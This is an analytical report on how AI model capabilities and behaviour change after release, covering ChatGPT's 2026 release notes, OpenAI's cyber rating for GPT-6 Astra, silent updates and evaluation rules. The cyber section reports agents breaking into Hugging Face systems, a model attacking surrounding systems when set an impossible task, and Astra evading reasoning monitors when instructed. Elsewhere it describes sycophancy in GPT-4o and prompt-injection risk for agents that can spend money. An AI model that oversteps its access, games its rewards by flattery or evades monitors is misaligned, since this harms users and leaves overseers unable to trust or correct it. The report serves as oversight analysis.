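- **The Meetings plugin (29 September)** takes notes on what people say in a meeting. This is close to what audio uploads made possible a week later, which counts as an ability. Meetings counts as a tool connection because OpenAI offers it as a plugin for a particular source of sound, while audio uploads let users add recordings of any kind to a conversation.
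- **Parallel agents in GPT-6 Pro (16 October)** count as an ability because the system can now divide up a task and work on several parts at once. But OpenAI named no task that GPT-6 Pro could finish only with this change, and it may just do the old tasks faster.
- **ChatGPT Wallet (13 November)** gives a dot a substitute payment credential, so that neither the dot nor the shop sees the user's card details. It counts as a tool connection because ChatGPT's browser could already complete payments in August, if the user confirmed them.

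If all three were classified differently, the number of new abilities would be four. Defensible counts range from two to five.

The entry for 7 October also combines several changes. GPT-6 can start answering while it continues to think or use tools, and then add further findings. This lets users start reading sooner, but it isn't a new kind of task. GPT-6 can also choose to answer with a diagram, a calculator or a game. ChatGPT could already produce interactive content in August, so the main change is that a new model reached the Chat tab.

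Counting each entry once can miss an ability that is part of a larger announcement. On 4 November OpenAI released a new image model, ChatGPT Images 2.6, which can make short looping animations. Because the animations came with a new model, they do not count as an addition to an old one, but they still gave users a new kind of output.

New models can also lack abilities that older ones had. OpenAI introduced GPT-Live, its current voice model, in July 2026. On 10 November it announced that it would retire the older voice modes a month later, but would keep the older model running for live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live could do both. Subscribers first got those two abilities in December 2024.

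The count covers only one of OpenAI's logs. OpenAI publishes separate notes for models, developers, and business and university customers. *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of OpenAI's company-wide release notes, includes a 12 November change to administrators' controls that is missing from Releasebot's copy of the ChatGPT notes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) repeats the GPT-6.1 Terra announcement, so adding the logs together would count some changes twice.

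### Dots

A dot is an agent with its own computer in the cloud. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do without asking. The dot then keeps working between conversations and brings back results for review. Unlike ChatGPT agent, which also had a virtual computer but worked on one request at a time, a dot can take on a continuing responsibility, such as keeping a sales tracker up to date.

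OpenAI first offered dots to adults on its Pro and Business Premium plans, and left out Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Those Pro users got access 64 days later, along with Plus subscribers in supported regions. In the meantime OpenAI gave dots more ways to act:

- From 28 October, some US users could exchange text messages with their dot, and the dot could text them first.
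- From 13 November, it could use Wallet to buy things, with the user approving each purchase by fingerprint or face scan.
- From 19 November, it could make suggestions from connected health data, such as a new time for a workout when a meeting got in the way.
- From 2 December, it could sign in to supported websites with the user's saved passwords, if the user approved.

These changes matter for safety, even though most are not new abilities under the definitions used here. An assessment of dots on 29 September would have covered an agent without access to Wallet or saved passwords. Prompt injection becomes more dangerous when the agent can spend money or enter private accounts. User approval is a useful safeguard, but only if people check what they are approving.

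OpenAI published some safety information about dots on 29 September, the day of their release, as an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In its change log, OpenAI describes dots as built on "existing model and agent capabilities". If that is right, Astra could already do the underlying work on 3 September, and the 26 days before dots were released are better evidence of how quickly OpenAI can build a product around a model than of how quickly it can give a model new abilities.

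### Which notes name a model

OpenAI named the model in two of the three entries about added abilities. Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra at launch. The parallel agents belong to GPT-6 Pro, and the Pro setting also used Astra, according to the entry for 7 October. For audio uploads, OpenAI said only that availability may vary by model. The entry doesn't specify whether GPT-6 processes the sound itself or receives a transcript from another model, so audio uploads are an addition to ChatGPT but not clearly to GPT-6.

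All ten entries for new models name the model, but none of the 16 entries for tool connections identifies a particular model version. This may not matter much for a plugin that reads a calendar, because several models can use it. It matters more for Wallet, because the model's judgement affects what it tries to buy.

A name given at launch can also go out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, but when it extended dots to more users on 2 December, it did not say whether dots still ran on the original Astra.

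### The cyber functions OpenAI held back

Astra also had an ability on release day that most users could not use. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a level in its Preparedness Framework, for cybersecurity. It then delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, and confirmed the rating 25 days after the announcement in *Path to Astra* (2026).

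A model reaches the Critical level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced security functions in stages. The public version can review code for security problems and write patches, but OpenAI trained it to refuse more advanced work, such as showing that a flaw can be exploited. A small group of testers got access to the advanced functions first. Daybreak Blue, a program for defensive work, would then extend access to more people. At launch, OpenAI also promised less restrictive safeguards through Daybreak "in the coming weeks", so that defenders could confirm suspected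 flaws and analyse malicious software. OpenAI did not give the conditions for joining or a date for each stage in either announcement.

Codex Security Cloud, added on 29 September, gives customers a more limited kind of access to the restricted Daybreak Blue models. The feature checks customers' code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for flaws and proposes fixes. Customers can use the models only within this feature, so they can't direct them freely at other targets. This seems a sensible intermediate step, although its safety depends on OpenAI checking that customers have a right to the code they submit.

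The ChatGPT notes up to 2 December have no entry about opening the advanced functions to ordinary subscribers. By that date, the lag for these subscribers had passed 90 days.

### The tests behind the cyber rating

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model for cybersecurity. The percentages are success rates without the safeguards of the public version.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
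|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (known software flaws) | 100.0% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, flaws disclosed June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym (known software flaws) | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench (understanding programs without their source code) | 88.0% | 55.9% |

OpenAI built the second test because the models might have seen the older flaws during training. It contains 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Both models scored far lower on it, so prior exposure may have inflated their scores on the first test, though the newer flaws may also be harder. Astra's score was still about seven times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which OpenAI began disclosing to the software's maintainers.

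The most direct evidence for Astra's Critical rating comes from tests in which experts set it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found new flaws in both and made working attacks from them. The experts ran these tests because most benchmarks use known flaws, so benchmarks alone would not have justified the rating.

These results describe roughly what approved testers can get. For the public version, Astra's refusal rate is more relevant. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past classifiers and other checks. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

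Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt harmless work, including long-running tasks and tasks unrelated to security. If an action is flagged, ChatGPT users may be able to review it and continue, but a task sent through the API stops.

OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might attack a system without being asked. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI built a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible task and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Astra never did so. OpenAI reported an attack rate for GPT-5.6 Sol of 56% on 1 September and 48% two days later, apparently on the same test.

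On 9 September OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of these results. It clarified which tests it had built after training, and cautioned that seeing no failures in testing does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. Astra may also detect that it is being tested.

OpenAI uses automatic monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. But Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The card's safety overview reports no such evasion in ordinary use, but this ability weakens a safeguard that long-running agents such as dots particularly need.

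According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations, which will examine its models and safeguards with access to internal systems. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they may not cover tools that OpenAI adds for customers.

### Missing test results in the release notes

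OpenAI gave benchmark scores in only one of the 71 entries, the one for GPT-6.2 in the Chat tab on 23 November. That was also the only entry that referred readers to a system card. GPT-6.2 scored 71.7% on image understanding, up from 47.4% for GPT-6 in the same tab, and 78.1% on following difficult instructions, up from 62.5%. Its answers met OpenAI's safety policies in 91–94% of challenging conversations, up from 77–80%. OpenAI ran these tests itself and did not say in the entry how many questions they included.

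Results missing from an entry often exist elsewhere. The entry for Astra on 3 September contains no scores, although OpenAI published dozens on a separate launch page that day. OpenAI did not mention the appendix in the system card in its entry for dots. For texting with dots, it referred to "extensive penetration testing", meaning attempts to break into the system to find weaknesses, but gave no results. It cited no evaluation in the entries for audio uploads and parallel agents, and warned only that audio transcripts may contain errors and that performance may vary between languages.

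## Changes made under an unchanged model name

Developers also change released models without adding an ability they could list in release notes. New training or a new system prompt can make a model better at mathematics, quicker to refuse or more flattering, while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a silent update if it affects users and the developer has not publicly tied it to a named version and an effective date. Few well-documented changes meet this definition, because outsiders can seldom study a change that the developer has not documented at all.

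### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They sent the same prompts to both snapshots of each model through the API, with the default system prompt and little randomness. The current version of their paper, from October 2023, covers eight tasks.

| Task | Questions | Percentage measured | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
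|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number | 1,000 | Correct | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting happy numbers | 500 | Correct | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Answered directly | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Opinion surveys | 1,506 | Answered | 97.6 | 23.4 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Questions that need several facts, with an agent program | 7,405 | Exactly right | 1.2 | 37.8 | 22.8 | 14.0 |
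| Easy programming problems | 50 | Runs as delivered and passes tests | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| US medical licensing exam | 340 | Correct | 86.6 | 82.1 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
| Visual reasoning | 467 | Exactly right | 24.6 | 27.2 | 10.9 | 14.3 |

GPT-4's June result on opinion surveys is 22.1% in the paper's text and 23.4% in its chart. A happy number is one that reaches 1 if you keep replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits. For example, 13 becomes 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 becomes 1.

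Random variation explains little of this. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its survey answers between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran the same snapshot twice, it changed only 2.8% of its answers for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June one. Some changes were for the better and others for the worse. GPT-4, for instance, became harder to misuse. It answered 78% of sensitive questions in March and 31% in June when a popular jailbreak was added to them.

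### Lost ability or changed behaviour

The first version of the paper covered fewer tasks, and its result on prime numbers got wide attention. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and only 2.4% in June. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, which OpenAI denied, and they took the paper as confirmation. Zaharia said the paper did not suggest this.

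Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the paper showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model may have a capability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt. They argued that models acquire capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, which developers never repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and can bring out or suppress a capability. A model's capabilities should therefore stay much the same between snapshots, even if its behaviour changes a lot.

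Every number in the original prime-number test was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes" or 0% by always answering "no", without checking any of the numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that both snapshots of both models were equally bad at the task.

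Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, which makes it possible to compare GPT-4 with some simple strategies.

| Who answers | Primes correct | Composites correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| Someone who always says "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Someone who checks only the last digit | 100% | about 67% | about 84% |

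The strategy in the last row is to answer "composite" for numbers that are even or end in 5, and "prime" for the rest. About 67% of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, so it gets that share of them right. The March snapshot's scores are close to this strategy's, though that doesn't prove it used the same shortcut. The snapshot's answers set out a proper method and listed the primes to divide by, but Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that they often skipped the divisions and went straight to a conclusion. The answers also included the false statement that 4,323 leaves a remainder when divided by 3. Chen and colleagues judged the snapshot more favourably after reading its reasoning on eight randomly chosen numbers, which they found mostly sound, with seven correct answers.

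The two teams also used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, while Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, so checking the last digit would never have helped. This probably explains why the March snapshot appeared only to guess in Narayanan and Kapoor's test but got 70% of composites right in Chen and colleagues' test.

Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right that the fall from 97.6% to 2.4% was mostly a switch from one default answer to the other. But their claim that all the snapshots were equally bad doesn't hold for ordinary numbers, where GPT-4 did much better than chance in March and barely better than chance in June.

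By June, GPT-4 had largely stopped reasoning in writing. When Chen and colleagues told it to think step by step, its answers to questions about primes averaged 638 characters in March and fewer than 4 in June. The happy-number results show the effect more clearly, because switching between two default answers cannot explain them. Without the instruction, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June, and with it, 83.6% in March and 35.2% in June. The June snapshot was no worse at answering immediately, but it no longer followed the instruction that had made the March snapshot good at the task.

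The programming result has a similar explanation. Chen and colleagues asked for only code, but the June snapshot wrapped its code in formatting marks that stopped the code from running. When they removed the extra text, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

These results fit changed behaviour better than lost capability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later said in a set of slides that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability. That capability helps only users who know they need a new prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that software built on the API can break when the model's behaviour changes. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, Willison doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, but thought the lack of release notes might be the bigger story.

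The change from the March snapshot to the June one was not a silent update by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, because both snapshots had public names and dates. Chen and colleagues could not have compared them without those names.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI came closer to a silent update in April 2025, when it changed GPT-4o inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time,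 according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had made several changes to the training at once to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal, a rating that guides reinforcement learning, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in its early assessment OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It published no experiment that separated the effects.

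OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

- Its standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- Its safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.
- In an A/B test, where a small number of users tried the new version, they seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who talked with the model said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

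OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its researchers had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update because of its good scores and users' reactions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The A/B test was particularly unlikely to catch the problem. OpenAI judges such tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ones, so a model that had learned to please users should do well.

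OpenAI did not announce the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that it had included too little about the changes in its release notes. It had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models "whether “subtle” or not", with an explanation of known limitations. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

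### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

A model can also become more capable under the same name. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well it could attack computer networks. AISI later got access to a newer checkpoint, a version of the model's weights saved further into its development.

AISI tests models on two simulated networks. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" includes operational technology, which controls industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so, and averaged 22 steps. It could not finish Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability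 advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

Twice as many completions sounds like a large improvement, but ten attempts are very few. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two checkpoints were in fact equally good. Together they finished The Last Ones 9 times in 20 attempts. If chance alone decided which attempts succeeded, the probability that exactly k of the 9 successes belonged to the earlier checkpoint would be

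P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding up the cases from k = 0 to k = 3 gives 31,060 / 167,960, or about 18.5%. An equally large difference in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37. In other words, two equally good checkpoints would differ by this much or more in over a third of such comparisons. The result on The Last Ones is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

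The Cooling Tower results strengthen the case but don't make it conclusive. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts and failed them all, the difference between 0 and 3 completions gives a p-value of 0.21. A combined exact test, which allows for the different difficulty of the two ranges, compares 3 completions in total with 9 and gives a p-value of about 0.07. Even one completion of Cooling Tower shows that a model can do the task. Ten failures would not rule out that ability, because a model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

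Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides better evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, the newer version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The earlier version was much weaker and close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The index is not fully independent of AISI's results because it includes AISI's ranges, but it also includes larger tests, such as one with 898 software flaws.

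AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what leading models can do. In this case, however, the improvement may have come before release. Epoch AI describes the earlier checkpoint as internal and the newer one as the version that Anthropic gave to its partners on 7 April. If that description is right, AISI's first results understated the abilities of the model that the partners received. The shared name also caused confusion in the public debate, as Epoch AI found that some people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had relied on results from the earlier checkpoint.

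### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Developers could prevent such confusion by documenting which version they tested and which version they sell. In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which rates how well nine companies do this: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its 29 questions cover version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and support for outside monitoring.

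The highest possible score was 37 points, and the average was 16.4, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Cohere scored 22, but the questions about chatbots did not apply to it, so it earned a slightly larger share of its available points than OpenAI did. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals.

| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
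| Uses version numbers or dates in model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents identifiers that customers can fix to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Allows outside benchmarking in its terms of service | 3 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias currently stands for | 2 of 9 |
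| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider match an API response to a safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses | 0 of 7 |

For one changelog question, the paper gives inconsistent counts of the companies that document changes in the behaviour of existing versions. The count is four of nine in the text but three of nine in the score printed beside it. Either way, most companies announce new models and prices more reliably than changes to models already on sale.

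OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 reports safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers call dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores, so readers can't use it to trace them to a particular version. Anthropic was the only company to name a fixed snapshot, but some of the figures for dangerous capabilities in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 are the highest results from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards.

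The same model can also behave differently depending on who runs it. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven companies that host other developers' models for customers. Microsoft's Azure filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's own API does not. Only one of the seven, Together AI, disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers. Another host, Replicate, gives every deployment an identifier computed from its contents, so a tester can later check that a model is exactly the same. Better disclosure is therefore technically possible, at least for hosted open-weight models.

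### DeepSeek's aliases

Abraham and Bucknall's main example of a model changing under the same name is "deepseek-chat". DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists ten releases under that name between 17 May 2024 and 1 December 2025, with gaps of 7 to 150 days and an average gap of 63 days. Some of the changes were large. On DeepSeek's own tests, the June 2024 release raised the score on a set of mathematics problems from 55% to 71%, and the March 2025 release raised the score on a harder mathematics contest from 39.6% to 59.4%.

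DeepSeek gave each of these updates a version name and a date. But developers whose software called "deepseek-chat" got the new model each time without changing any code. They would have learned of the change only from DeepSeek's announcements or from a difference in the answers. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name to another model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would retire the name on 24 July.

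DeepSeek has continued this practice with names that contain a version number. On 31 July 2026, 98 days after V4-Flash's release, it began serving a new version under the name "deepseek-v4-flash". The architecture and size were the same, and DeepSeek had redone only the post-training. The company reported that the new version performed far better on agent tasks than the preview of V4-Pro, its higher-end model. If so, post-training alone can greatly raise what a model achieves, and Narayanan and Kapoor's division between fixed capabilities and changing behaviour seems too simple for current models. DeepSeek also kept the model name when it released the finished V4-Pro on 13 August (DeepSeek, 2026).

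On 10 September DeepSeek temporarily redirected "deepseek-v4-flash" from V4-Flash, a text model, to its successor, V4.1 Flash, so software using the old name reached a model that could also understand images. V4.1 Flash received new weights 37 days later, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents, rose from 31.2 to 42.3. DeepSeek ran both tests and may have used different scaffolds, so the new weights may not explain the whole gain. On 13 November, 64 days after the release, DeepSeek let developers turn on web search and file reading for the model under the same name.

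### How far to trust the Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall fixed the scoring rules in advance, collected more than 270 pieces of evidence and used archived pages to reconstruct how documents had changed. Wherever every company scored zero, they searched for counterexamples.

Only one person assigned the scores. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so it is unclear how often two raters would agree. This uncertainty matters most for questions that need judgement, such as whether a changelog describes changes in behaviour. The two different counts for that question, and the mistake about whether "claude-sonnet-4-6" is an alias, suggest that some details need checking. Abraham and Bucknall could inspect only part of Meta's service because Meta restricted access to its API during some of the study.

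The score of 0 of 9 for matching a response to an evaluation depends on Abraham and Bucknall's strict standard, which requires a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers in use are the ones the company tested. A customer who trusts Anthropic's identifiers could probably match some of its models to their system cards. That may be enough for an ordinary customer, but a regulator investigating the company would need the stricter standard.

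The Scorecard measures what companies disclose at one point in time and doesn't count silent updates, so a low score also doesn't mean that a company changes its models secretly. Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for when a company should have to disclose a change or test the model again, but their data cannot show how many changes such rules would apply to.

Outsiders could estimate the number by sending a model the same prompts every week and looking for sudden changes in its answers. Six of the nine companies have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it. Cohere prohibits it explicitly, while the other five place restrictions on using their services to develop competing products. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports.

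## Rules on when a changed model must be evaluated again

A developer that changes a model after release may have to test it again or update its safety report. Laws in the European Union and California set some of these duties. The larger AI companies set others for themselves in safety frameworks, which describe how they test for catastrophic risks and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Most of the rules apply to changes that are "significant", "substantial" or "material", and few give a numerical threshold. The best-known threshold, a share of the original training compute, doesn't apply to the company that built the model.

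### The European Union

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models and places extra duties on the most powerful ones, which it calls models with systemic risk. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes legally responsible for it as a provider. The main test, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute:

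C(modification) > C(original) / 3

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a modifier uses a substitute threshold if it doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. This threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other models.

A company that passes the threshold usually has to document only what it added, such as its own training data. But if the model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for such models and must notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

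Most fine-tuning falls below the threshold, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges. The ways of adding abilities that use the least compute fall far below it. Teaching Toolformer to use its tools took about 0.1% of the original compute, and connecting a browser without further training requires no training compute. The Commission can still find a low-compute modification significant because it judges cases individually, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). But a modifier can't be sure in advance which of these modifications will count.

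The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything that company does to the model after the main training run, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer could use half the original compute on fine-tuning without legally creating a new model.

The original developer of a model with systemic risk must instead keep its safety report up to date. This duty comes from the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how OpenAI applies the Code. Under the framework, OpenAI will update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. The framework's examples are further post-training that materially changes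 the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. The example of new integrations is the most relevant to added abilities because it covers changes that don't alter the weights.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
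- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

A company often can't tell whether capabilities have materially changed until it runs some tests. OpenAI's framework says the company may run "lighter-touch" evaluations to check, for example when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed, but doesn't commit it to running them. Committing to run a short test after adding each major new tool would make the rest of the rule much more reliable.

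### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no minimum size for a substantial modification, but large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide what qualifies. They face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A vague criterion is therefore difficult to enforce.

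OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is also its framework under the California law. The framework gives specific triggers for updating a report on models subject to the EU AI Act, but no separate threshold for a substantial modification in California.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not govern changes developers made in 2026. New York based the final version largely on California's law, so developers will probably face the same uncertainty about how large a modification must be before a model has to be evaluated again.

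### Company frameworks

Anthropic used to have some of the clearest triggers. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies revise their frameworks, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for more efficient training methods. Anthropic used calendar time for the elicitation improvements because it had no good way to measure their effect. A senior official at the company could also order an assessment at any time.

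In version 3.0, published in 2026, Anthropic dropped both triggers and committed to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. Zhu counts this as a weakening, which is debatable because the longest wait between scheduled assessments is about the same as before and the shortest is half as long. But a sudden jump in compute no longer triggers an assessment by itself.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set numerical thresholds for re-evaluation in their first frameworks. OpenAI's, a beta version from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning.

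The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies more on judgement. It covers new frontier models and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as a major new feature, if earlier safety reports no longer apply as a result. OpenAI can reopen an assessment when new data appears, and it planned automated tests for models it updates without full retraining, as The Decoder reported. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release.

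Under a footnote in the same version, models that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or compresses from a model below the "High" capability level will ordinarily need no additional safeguards. This is reasonable for compressed copies, which seldom gain abilities, but riskier for fine-tuned models, since DeepSeek reported large gains for V4-Flash after redoing only the post-training.

OpenAI may soon change these rules. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) report that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it still referred readers to its announcement of the 2025 version.

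Google DeepMind loosened its commitment to revisit earlier conclusions. It had said it would update a model's safety case, the written argument that the model's risks are acceptable, through red teaming. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, it says only that it may update safety cases if it considers this necessary. It also removed a number from one of its capability thresholds. A model used to reach this threshold if it sped up AI development substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate from 2020 to 2024. The newer wording mentions only substantial acceleration from historical rates. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six, by Zhu's count.

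### How firm the commitments are

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

They argue that companies should check safeguards throughout a model's life, because better scaffolds and new attack methods can make safeguards inadequate even if the model stays the same. Most frameworks contained few commitments that outsiders could check. Companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for major decisions like pausing development. The rules on repeated testing have the same weakness, since OpenAI "may" run lighter evaluations and Google DeepMind "may" update a safety case.

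These scores measure written commitments. A company may test its models more often than its framework requires, or fail to do what it promised. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural for a field this young.

Zhu studied what readers can learn when companies revise these documents, tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequences. For eight of the revisions, the company published some account of what it had changed.

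Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. For 252 of them (64%), the company's account omitted the fact that the particular commitment had changed, the direction of the change, or both. The account named the commitment or the group it belonged to in 134 of these cases, but did not mention the other 118 (30% of all material changes) at all.

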